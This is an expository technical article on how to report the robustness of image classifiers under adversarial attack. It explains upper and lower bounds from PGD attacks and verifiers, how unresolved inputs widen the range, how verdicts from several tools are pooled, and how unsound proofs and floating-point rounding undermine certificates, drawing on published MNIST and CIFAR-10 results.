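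Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) note in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that an attack alone gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Each adversarial example moves one input from U to F and lowers the upper bound by 1/N. Anyone can check an adversarial example by confirming that it lies within ε of the original input and that the network misclassifies it. Some verifiers' counterexamples fail this check because of rounding errors.

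### How PGD searches

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a loss, a number that rises as the network's score for the correct label falls behind the others. For one image x, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of x in every coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
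4. Move any coordinate that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the network gives the wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a single formula:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

Suppose ε is 8/255 and a pixel's value is 100 on the 0–255 scale. The attack may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the pixel is at 107 and the next step adds 2, the projection moves it from 109 back to 108. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum pixel value. Xiao and colleagues used 40 such steps per image.

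PGD follows the slope of the margin from its starting point, so it can miss an adversarial example. Suppose an input has a single coordinate, which the attack may set anywhere from −1 to 1. The margin of the correct class has two low points, 0.2 at −0.4 and −0.1 at 0.8, with a peak between them at 0.5. The input is not robust, because the margin is negative near 0.8. With small steps, however, any attack that starts to the left of 0.5 ends near −0.4, where the margin is still positive. Only starting points to the right of 0.5, a quarter of the range, lead to the adversarial example, so one random start succeeds one time in four.

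Tjeng and colleagues describe the same effect for real networks. PGD with one random start succeeds with a probability equal to the share of the allowed region from which the search leads to an adversarial example. Evaluators therefore often restart the attack from several random points and count the input as falsified if any attempt succeeds. If each start succeeds with probability q, then k independent starts succeed with probability

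1 − (1 − q)^k

If a single start has a 25% chance of finding the adversarial example, ten independent starts find it 94% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, even 100 starts find it less than 10% of the time. Restarts can lower the upper bound, but they cannot verify an unresolved input, however many of them fail.

### Attack alone or attack and verifier together

Complete verifiers also find adversarial examples, so an author can compute the upper bound with or without the ones the verifier finds. Suppose that in the hypothetical test PGD found 80 of the 100 falsified images and the verifier found the other 20. The accuracy under attack is then (1,000 − 150 − 80)/1,000, or 77%. This is a valid upper bound, but it is two points higher than the 75% obtained from both sources. Reporting 60% beside 77% suggests that 17% of the images are unresolved, when only 15% are.

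Xiao and colleagues published both upper bounds for the same networks. They trained MNIST networks on adversarial examples at ε = 0.1, added techniques that speed up verification, and ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues for up to 120 seconds per image. The figures below are percentages of the 10,000 test images, and each row includes the techniques of the rows above it. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

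| Added technique | Upper bound from PGD | Upper bound from verifier | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 95.25 | 95.98 | 82.17 | 13.81 |
| Removal of weights close to zero | 95.38 | 94.93 | 89.13 | 5.80 |
| Removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 95.12 | 94.45 | 91.58 | 2.87 |
| Penalty on undecided ReLUs | 95.13 | 94.38 | 94.33 | 0.05 |

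In the first row, PGD gives the tighter upper bound because it broke some images on which the verifier timed out. As timeouts become rarer, the verifier's upper bound drops below PGD's. An author should therefore combine the results image by image and count an image as falsified if either PGD or the verifier broke it.

Readers often cannot calculate this combined upper bound from published percentages. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network from the same paper had 50.69% ordinary accuracy and 7.09% certified accuracy. PGD broke 19.41% of all images and the verifier broke 17.23%, so the paper's two upper bounds are 31.28% and 33.46%. The combined bound is 31.28% if PGD broke every image that the verifier broke, and 14.05% if they broke entirely different images. The published percentages do not show where the combined bound falls between these two values.

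The two ends of a range must also come from the same images. Xiao and colleagues verified their larger networks only on the first 1,000 test images to limit computation. Their PGD figures for these networks, such as 93.25%, are not multiples of 0.1%, so they must come from more than 1,000 images. For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 59.6% and the verifier's upper bound was 83.7%, both on the 1,000 images. Pairing the 59.6% with the 93.25% would make the range almost ten points wider than the verifier's, and its ends would be measured on different sets of images.

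### Why the range is exactly as wide as the unresolved share

When both ends use the same images and the same verdicts, the distance between them is

(V + U)/N − V/N = U/N

The four counts are compatible with every value in this range, so the verdicts alone cannot narrow it. If U is zero, the two bounds are equal and the run gives the true robust accuracy of the test set.

Statisticians face the same problem when some outcomes in a study are missing. Suppose 1,000 people are asked a yes-or-no question, and 600 answer yes, 250 answer no and 150 do not reply. The share who would say yes lies between 60% and 75%, the same range as for the hypothetical network. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind, which assume nothing about the missing answers. The range is as wide as the share of missing answers, or for the network, the share of unresolved images. Unlike sampling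 error, the network's range would stay about as wide with a larger test set, because about the same share of images would be unresolved.

An assumption about the unresolved images can narrow the range, and the one behind the resolved-only rate is strong enough to reduce it to a single number. A weaker assumption would be that the unresolved images are robust no more often than the correctly classified images the verifier settled, which is 600 out of 700 in the example. The upper bound would then fall from 75% to 72.9%, while the lower bound would stay at 60%. The narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption, so an author who uses one should also report the range without it.

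### The table of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake

Tjeng and colleagues published an early and unusually complete set of such ranges. They ran PGD and their own complete verifier, limited to 1,200 seconds per image, on eleven combinations of network and radius. Their table reports error, so subtracting its lower bounds from 100% gives upper bounds on accuracy. The verifier found an adversarial example for every image that PGD broke, so its upper bound already includes PGD's results.

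All figures in the converted table below are percentages. "LP" and "SDP" mark training methods that minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss, computed with a linear program or a semidefinite relaxation respectively. "PGD" marks training on adversarial examples. MNIST pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.4 allows each pixel to change by up to 40% of the full range.

| Images and ε | Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Upper bound, PGD alone | Upper bound, with verifier | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
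|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large convolutional, LP | 98.81 | 97.38 | 97.27 | 97.26 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional, LP | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional, PGD | 99.04 | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Two hidden layers, PGD | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 90.26 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | One hidden layer, SDP | 95.82 | 88.49 | 85.64 | 69.19 | 16.45 |
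| MNIST, 0.2 | Small convolutional, LP | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 89.32 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large convolutional, LP | 88.84 | 80.30 | 75.88 | 75.81 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small convolutional, LP | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 74.21 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Small convolutional, LP | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 51.02 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small convolutional, LP | 60.86 | 51.77 | 50.16 | 49.80 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, LP | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.71 | 22.40 | 0.31 |

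The verifier settled every image in five of the eleven cases, so for those the table gives the exact robust accuracy and shows how far off the PGD estimate was. At ε = 0.1, PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the small LP-trained network by 0.27 points. The LP-trained network for ε = 0.4 has the same architecture, but PGD overstated its robust accuracy by almost ten points, with an error of 39.22% under attack compared with a true error of 48.98%. PGD found adversarial examples for 1,309 of the correctly classified test images at ε = 0.4 and missed another 976 images for which the verifier found them.

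The best certified bound for that network before this work was also far off, at 37.51%, so its accuracy was known only to lie between 37.51% and 60.78%. The exact value, 51.02%, is at least nine points from either bound.

Verifying the small LP-trained network on all 10,000 images at ε = 0.1 took about ten hours on eight processor cores. The SDP-trained network averaged 312 seconds per image, or about 36 days for the whole test set on the same machine, and 1,645 images remained unresolved.

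Tjeng and colleagues also verified the small LP-trained network at ε = 0.1 using three optimisation programs. The commercial program Gurobi settled every image, giving an exact value of 95.62%. The free program Cbc gave a range of 95.18% to 95.70%, and GLPK, also free, gave 92.70% to 96.50%. PGD and the best earlier verifier together gave 94.18% to 95.89%. All three ranges contain the exact value, as valid bounds must.

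### Where PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues investigated which adversarial examples PGD fails to find. Their verifier can compute the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They grouped MNIST test images by this distance and ran PGD on each image from one random starting point, against the four small LP-trained networks for ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. This fits the account of starting points, because when the nearest example lies just inside the allowed region, PGD is likely to reach it from only a small part of that region. At the same distance, PGD also did better against the networks trained for smaller perturbations, as long as the distance was well below ε.

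The non-robust images that PGD misses therefore tend to be those that are almost robust at the chosen radius ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside ε. The network would appear robust under PGD but be vulnerable at the tested radius. Training on PGD examples could also produce this property unintentionally, since it penalises only the failures that PGD finds.

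What PGD misses also depends on the gradients it receives. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) studies networks whose internal signals are only 0 or 1. The function that produces these signals is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. The attacker has to substitute the gradient of a smoother function. On one small network, a better substitute raised the attack's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%, with no change in the network.

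Jia and Rinard's verifier determined whether these networks were robust on every image, so they could measure how much PGD overstated robustness. On a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, trained with a common substitute, accuracy under PGD (the upper bound) was 22.79% and true robust accuracy was 11.13%. Retraining the network with a substitute adjusted during training to make the attack as strong as possible raised the upper bound by less than two points, to 24.69%, and true robust accuracy by nearly nine, to 20.08%.

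### Pooling the verdicts of several verifiers

Pooling the proofs of several sound verifiers can raise certified accuracy. Evaluators can also pool valid counterexamples, which lower the upper bound. An input stays unresolved only if every tool failed on it, and each input that leaves U shrinks the range by 1/N.

The SDP-trained network in the table is the one, mentioned earlier, on which the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues timed out on 372 images that an incomplete verifier had certified. The complete verifier certified 69.19% of the test images and the incomplete one 65.23%. Together the two tools verified

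6,919 + 372 = 7,291 images

This raises certified accuracy to 72.91%. The upper bound stays at 85.64% because proofs do not change V + U. The unresolved share falls from 16.45% to 12.73%.

Of the incomplete verifier's 6,523 certificates, 6,151 covered images that the complete verifier also proved. The complete verifier alone proved another 768 images, and the incomplete verifier alone proved 372. This calculation is possible only because Tjeng and colleagues mention the 372 in a footnote. From the two percentages alone, a reader could conclude only that the pooled figure is at least 69.19%. Authors who publish a verdict for each image let others pool results without rerunning the verifiers.

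Pooling works only for verdicts on the same network. Tjeng and colleagues also made the SDP-trained network easier to verify by setting its smallest weights to zero and rescaling the rest. The first column below gives the share of hidden-layer weights they set to zero. In all three modified versions, they also set 25% of the output layer's weights to zero. All figures are percentages.

| Hidden-layer weights set to zero | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound | Unresolved |
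|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 95.82 | 69.19 | 85.64 | 16.45 |
| 50 | 95.78 | 74.75 | 85.40 | 10.65 |
| 80 | 95.78 | 81.74 | 84.97 | 3.23 |
| 90 | 95.07 | 81.24 | 82.03 | 0.79 |

Certified accuracy rises by 12.55 points between the first and third rows, but this does not show that the modified network is more robust. The upper bound falls slightly, and most of the rise may come from the verifier finishing on more images. The proofs for the modified network also do not apply to the original, since the two can classify the same image differently. Someone who needs a guarantee could still prefer to deploy the modified network, because it has certificates for more images and its ordinary accuracy is almost as high.

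### Other ways to publish the same information

Authors can report the share of timeouts instead of the upper bound. Jia and Rinard do this when they compare their networks with those of Xiao and colleagues, listing timeouts beside certified accuracy, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD. For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.3, they list 59.6% certified, 93.25% under PGD and 24.1% timed out. Adding the timeouts to certified accuracy gives 83.7%, the upper bound that Xiao and colleagues had published. The certified and PGD columns alone don't show that true robust accuracy on those images can't exceed 83.7%.

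A timeout column can also show that the verifier decided every image. Jia and Rinard's small network for MNIST at ε = 0.3 has 66.42% certified accuracy, 80.70% accuracy under PGD and no timeouts. Without the timeout count, the 14-point gap could come from a slow verifier or a weak attack. Since there were no timeouts, the gap shows that PGD missed adversarial examples for 14% of the images.

The radius for a single input can also be given as a range. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network is locally robust around it. For their ordinary MNIST networks, they search among 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart, for the point where queries stop yielding proofs of robustness and start yielding adversarial examples. Each query can run for up to an hour.

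Suppose the verifier proves robustness at radius 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds an adversarial example at 0.009. The critical ε lies between 0.003 and 0.009. Bosman and colleagues call the difference, 0.006, the verification gap. If no query had timed out, the gap would have been 0.002, the spacing of the radii.

These ranges give the accuracy range at every radius. At a chosen ε, an image is verified if its lower limit is at least ε, falsified if its upper limit is at most ε, and unresolved otherwise. Bosman and colleagues plot the two limits as separate curves and shade the area between them. The height of the shaded area at a given ε is the share of images unresolved there. They leave out misclassified images, so the shares are out of N − M.

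For 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, the search hit a timeout or other error inside the critical range for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs. Adversarially trained networks were harder. For one fully connected network on German traffic signs, the share of such cases rose from 63% with ordinary training to 85% with PGD training, and the average gap grew from 0.010 to 0.029.

The average gap understates the uncertainty unless readers also consult the column of unsolved images, because Bosman and colleagues compute the average only over images for which at least one query gave an answer. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, 61.7% of the test images had no answer at any radius, so the published average gap of 0.023 describes only the other 38.3%. Bosman and colleagues report the unsolved images, and they excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis because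 of them.

### Ranking networks by a range

The usual objection to ranges is that people cannot sort by them. A league table needs one number per network, and a range of 69% to 86% does not seem to show a buyer which of two models is better.

The lower end of the range is still certified accuracy, so it can be used to rank networks by what has been proved. The upper end then shows which positions in that ranking could change. Tjeng and colleagues tested five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, which form ten pairs. In nine pairs the ranges do not overlap, so the order of the two networks on these images is certain, even though three of the five networks have unresolved images. The remaining pair consists of the small convolutional networks. The LP-trained one has an exact accuracy of 95.62%, and the PGD-trained one has an accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. The PGD-trained network is more robust only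 if at least 284 of its 300 unresolved images are robust.

Ranking networks by their upper bounds would be a mistake, because a weaker attack, with fewer steps or restarts, would give every network a higher bound that is still valid. With PGD alone, the PGD-trained network leads that pair by 95.90% to 95.89%. Papers should therefore report the number of steps and restarts, the step size and the verifier's time limit with the upper bound, so that readers can judge how thorough the search for adversarial examples was.

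## What unresolved inputs turn out to be

Every way of scoring unresolved inputs is a guess about ρ, the share of them that are robust. The run itself cannot test the guess, but a later run with stronger tools can settle some of the inputs that the earlier one left open. If later work proves P of the U unresolved inputs robust and finds adversarial examples for A of them, then

P/U ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − A/U

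### Two networks settled almost completely

With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues left 36 images unresolved on their small convolutional CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and 31 on their residual CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran newer attacks and verifiers on all 10,000 test images for the same two networks and published the counts in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*.

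On the small network, Tjeng and colleagues verified 4,980 images and left 36 unresolved. The newer tools resolved every image and verified 5,015, so if both sets of verdicts are correct, 35 of the 36 were robust and one was not. On the residual network, earlier work verified 2,240 images and left 31 unresolved. The newer tools verified 2,243 and left one unresolved, so only three or four of the 31 were robust.

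The same verifier with the same time limit therefore had a ρ of 97% on the small network and 10% to 13% on the residual network. The true robust accuracy was almost exactly the old upper bound of 50.16% on the small network and the old certified accuracy of 22.40% on the residual network. The effect was small on both networks because fewer than 0.4% of the images were unresolved.

### What stronger verifiers proved

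*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares several generations of verifiers on the same networks. Its method, β-CROWN, improves the bounds inside branch and bound. When the search fixes a ReLU to one side of its bend, plain CROWN cannot use that restriction, so its bounds also cover inputs that violate it.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and the verifier is working on the half where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, with a margin of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. CROWN ignores the condition and computes a minimum of −1.5. β-CROWN subtracts β(x₁ − x₂) from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative within the half, so the minimum of the new expression is still a valid lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the expression is 0.5 everywhere, which proves that the margin is positive on this half. An optimiser searches for a good β, and a poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid.

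The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, on seven networks, with an upper bound from a 200-step PGD attack. SDP-FO uses semidefinite relaxations and takes two to three hours to verify one property. PRIMA relaxes several neurons together. The network names are those in the paper.

| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
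| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 57.5 |

Wang and colleagues copied the SDP-FO figures from that method's own paper, while the other columns describe the same 200 images per network. Several SDP-FO figures, such as 43.4%, are not multiples of 0.5%, so they cannot come from 200 images. The calculations below therefore exclude SDP-FO.

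Wang and colleagues also tested nine other networks on 1,000 images each. The next table converts the percentages for three networks from each group into image counts. It shows how many images CROWN and PRIMA left unresolved and how many of those β-CROWN must have proved.

| Network | Left by CROWN | Of these, proved by β-CROWN | Left by PRIMA | Of these, proved by β-CROWN | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
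| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv (200 images) | 151 | 139 (92%) | 64 | 52 (81%) | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv (200) | 87 | 50 (57%) | 54 | 17 (31%) | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 (200) | 40 | 21 (53%) | 20 | 1 (5%) | 19 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall (1,000) | 574 | 569 (99%) | 134 | 129 (96%) | 5 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 neurons (1,000) | 638 | 438 (69%) | 392 | 192 (49%) | 200 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (1,000) | 7 | 7 (100%) | not compared | not compared | 0 |

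The percentages are lower bounds on ρ. On all six networks, more than half of the images that CROWN left unresolved were robust, so scoring them as failures was usually wrong. On any of the networks, ρ could still be 100%, because every image in the last column may also be robust.

The lower limit is smaller for PRIMA than for CROWN on all five networks with figures for both. This is partly because a better verifier removes robust inputs from the unresolved group and leaves the non-robust ones. Suppose 145 of the 151 images CROWN left unresolved on the first network are robust, so ρ is 96%. After β-CROWN proves 139 of them robust, 12 images remain, of which six are robust, and ρ is 50%. A better attack raises ρ by removing non-robust inputs. ρ therefore depends on both the network and the tools used on it.

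Some of the images still unresolved in 2021 may be provable now, because verifiers have improved. One improvement is the use of cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. The verifier GCP-CROWN gets its cutting planes from a general-purpose optimisation solver, which may not return any before the time limit on large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead derives them from the verifier's own search. If the verifier has proved the property for the case where two particular neurons are both inactive, any counterexample must have at least one of them active. Adding that constraint can tighten the bounds elsewhere in the search tree. The paper reports that this method verifies more instances than earlier tools on a wide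 range of benchmarks.

### What stronger attacks falsified

Proofs can only raise the lower limit on ρ, so lowering the upper limit requires adversarial examples that ordinary attacks miss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives one for an MNIST image of a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's answer at ε = 0.1, but an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network classify the digit as a two. It lay in a corner of the allowed region, and the gradients did not reliably point towards it.

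BaB-Attack, the method of Zhang and colleagues, searches over the states of the network's neurons instead of moving through the input. Each ReLU is either active or inactive for a given input. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a solver can find its lowest margin exactly. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the attack narrows the search in three steps:

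1. Cheap attacks collect near misses, perturbed images whose margin is small but still positive.
2. A search from the top fixes several ReLUs at a time. It uses α,β-CROWN's bounds to discard combinations that cannot contain an adversarial example and favours those with the most negative bounds.
3. A search from the bottom starts at a near miss. It keeps the states of the ReLUs on which the near misses agree and lets a solver choose the rest.

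Zhang and colleagues ran it for up to an hour per image on hard inputs, which verifiers had failed to prove robust and attacks had failed to break. The attacks were AutoAttack, a standard collection, and two PGD variants, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts. The networks below are the six with many such inputs, all trained on adversarial examples. The counts are out of 10,000 test images.

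| Network and ε | Verified | Falsified earlier | Unresolved | Newly falsified | Highest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 57.4% |
| MNIST B, 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 32 | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 C, 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 D, 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 E, 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 6 | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 F, 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 26 | 97.8% |

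On network A, the attack broke 20 of the 47 images, so at most 27 can be robust. The resolved-only rate of 82.1% is equivalent to counting about 39 of them as robust, which makes it too high, but only by a little over a tenth of a percentage point.

Across all six networks, the attack broke 88 of 3,200 images and left 3,112 unresolved. These results don't establish that nearly all the unresolved images are robust, because a better attack might break more of them. Six other attacks, which search the input directly, had done much worse on the same images. The best of them, Square, broke four on network A, three on network B and none on the others. If Zhang and colleagues had used only those six, about 90% of network A's unresolved images would have looked robust.

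The number of images broken on network B depended heavily on the search. The search from the top broke six of the 616 images, and adding the search from the bottom raised this to 31. Zhang says in the conference presentation *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the attack is now part of α,β-CROWN. If users switch it on, the verifier's timeouts may therefore include fewer non-robust inputs than before.

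The order in which a verifier explores its search tree can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that first explores the parts of the tree most likely to contain a counterexample. If this finds counterexamples for more non-robust inputs before the time limit, a larger share of the inputs that still time out will be robust.

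### Instances that are robust by construction

When every tool fails on a real image, nobody knows whether the network is robust on it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* avoids this problem by using instances that are constructed to be robust. Its framework, VeriStress-GT, builds them in nine ways, and the experiments use 225 instances.

One method uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. In a simple version, a single input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the two neurons receive

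z₁ = x + 0.1 and z₂ = −x + 0.1

The inputs to the two ReLUs can each be negative, but they always sum to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. The network's score for the correct class is the larger of the two ReLU outputs, and its score for every other class is zero. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 and the network is robust. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately considers the impossible case in which both outputs are zero, so it cannot prove that the margin is positive. The actual instances have up to 128 such pairs and 100 inputs.

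Another method uses an optimisation solver to compute the exact distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, then sets ε slightly below that distance. A third uses layers that each shrink any change to the input, so little of it reaches the output. In a fourth, the classifier is a polynomial, and the input lies slightly more than ε from a known point where the predicted class changes. The label is less certain for these 22 polynomial instances, because a numerical search from 50 starting points is used to check that no other part of the boundary comes within ε, and it could miss such a part.

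Five verifiers attempted all 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds for most of them.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Timeout or "unknown" | Error or unsupported | Timeout or "unknown", share of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 32 | 0 | 14.2% |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 23 | 12 | 10.2% |
| PyRAT | 160 | 25 | 40 | 11.1% |
| Marabou | 122 | 41 | 57 | 18.2% |
| nnenum | 102 | 45 | 77 | 20.0% |

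The rows for NeuralSAT, Marabou and nnenum fall short of 225 by a combined eight because these tools reported counterexamples that cannot exist. For α,β-CROWN, certified accuracy on this set is 85.8%, while the resolved-only rate and the upper bound are both 100%, the correct value. The comparison favours those two figures by design because the set contains only robust instances. The experiment does not show how often timed-out inputs are robust in an ordinary test set.

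The hardware also affected the timeouts. All five tools ran on a server without graphics processors, on which α,β-CROWN normally relies for speed.

### Which inputs time out

α,β-CROWN's 32 timeouts were unevenly spread. Twelve came from the 31 instances with ε just below the exact distance, ten from 46 convolutional networks with paired neurons and six from the polynomial networks. On four of the nine constructions, with 90 instances between them, it had none.

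Proofs get harder as the allowed region gets closer to the boundary. In a separate test on polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN had 300 seconds for each of five instances per setting. It proved all five when the buffer between the allowed region and the known boundary point was 0.005, four when it was 0.001, and one when it was 0.0001. Raising the polynomial's degree from 16 to 22 cut the number of proofs from five to two. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300 made no difference.

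Verification is also harder when more ReLUs are undecided. Wang and colleagues call these ReLUs unstable, because the computed range of their input contains both negative and positive values. A looser method computes wider ranges and so counts more ReLUs as unstable.

The stress-testing paper compares the fraction of unstable neurons with a measure called the effective gradient dimension. This measure estimates how many input numbers the margin depends on. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes of the margin with respect to each input number, it is

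(|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

averaged over sampled points in the allowed region. If the margin responds to only one input number, the result is 1, and if it responds equally to 1,000, the result is 1,000. Slopes of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6.

The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. The paper's explanation is that when only a few inputs cause the sensitivity, a verifier can isolate them quickly. In an existing benchmark of convolutional networks, seven consecutive instances had effective dimensions above 1,000, and no more than two of the five tools certified any one of them.

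Neither measure accounts for every timeout. One construction has an effective dimension of about zero, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out on it as its interval bounds became looser. In a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, the interval bounds for 16 instances were below the smallest sampled margin by at least 200,000 times that margin. The paper suggests these loose bounds are the main obstacle there.

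None of these measures determines whether an unresolved input is robust. Robustness is hard to prove when the margin is positive but very small, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples whose distance from the input is close to ε. Inputs that are barely robust and inputs that are barely non-robust can therefore both be left unresolved.

### Why ρ does not transfer between networks

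No fixed value of ρ fits the evidence. It differed widely between the two CIFAR-10 networks of Tjeng and colleagues. Even for one network, it changes with the radius, verifier, time limit and attack, since each affects which inputs remain unresolved.

Using another network's ρ can therefore produce a large error when many inputs are unresolved. In the hypothetical example with 600 verified and 150 unresolved images out of 1,000, the small network's ρ would give a robust accuracy of 74.6%, and the residual network's would give 61.5%.

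An author can get a better estimate by rerunning a random sample of the run's own unresolved inputs with a much longer time limit. Suppose the author reruns 40 of the 150 images with ten times the limit. The verifier proves 25 robust, falsifies five and leaves ten unresolved. Within the sample, ρ is between 62.5% and 87.5%, which puts robust accuracy for the whole test set between about 69% and 73%, before accounting for sampling error. The 25 new proofs also raise certified accuracy from 60% to 62.5%, whether or not the sample is representative.

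## When a verdict is wrong

Certified accuracy and the upper bound are valid only if the verdicts behind them are correct. A false certificate is a proof for an input that is not robust, and it raises certified accuracy by 1/N. An invalid counterexample lies outside the allowed region or does not change the network's answer, and it can lower the upper bound by 1/N. Either error can also change the other figure, depending on what the correct verdict would have been.

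| Error | Change in V/N | Change in (V + U)/N |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved input reported as verified | +1/N | none |
| Falsified input reported as verified | +1/N | +1/N |
| Unresolved input reported as falsified | none | −1/N |
| Verified input reported as falsified | −1/N | −1/N |

If v of the certificates are false and c of the counterexamples are invalid, the valid range is

(V − v)/N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (V − v + U + c)/N

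The first error in the table is the most misleading because it also narrows the range. Suppose that 30 of the 150 unresolved images in the hypothetical example are robust, so true robust accuracy is 63%. A faulty verifier that marks all 150 as verified gives V = 750 and U = 0. Certified accuracy, the resolved-only rate and the upper bound are then all 75%, 12 points too high, and readers see no sign of uncertainty in the counts.

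Pooling results from several tools makes this worse, because an evaluator who accepts a proof from any of them also accepts every false proof from the least reliable one.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an error of this kind at the VNN-COMP 2023 competition. For a set of vision transformers, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every instance, and no participant falsified any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in Marabou's use of an external solver.

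### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A bug-free verifier can still certify a network that fails in use. Most proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result.

Suppose a network computes the margin of the correct class, from left to right, as

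2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5

In exact arithmetic, the margin is 0.5 and the network picks the right class. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so the margin becomes −0.5 and the network picks the wrong class. In 64-bit double precision, the margin is 0.5 again.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, for example by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this protects only the claim about the real-valued network. Interval propagation is also guaranteed to bound the floating-point result if the verifier knows which order of operations gives the smallest and largest values. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run, so the same input may give different outputs. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic helps only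 if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations and can flip their predictions in one computing environment while behaving normally in others. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. These networks are deliberate attacks, so the experiment does not show how often certificates fail for ordinary networks.

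Small discrepancies also occur without an attacker. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994.

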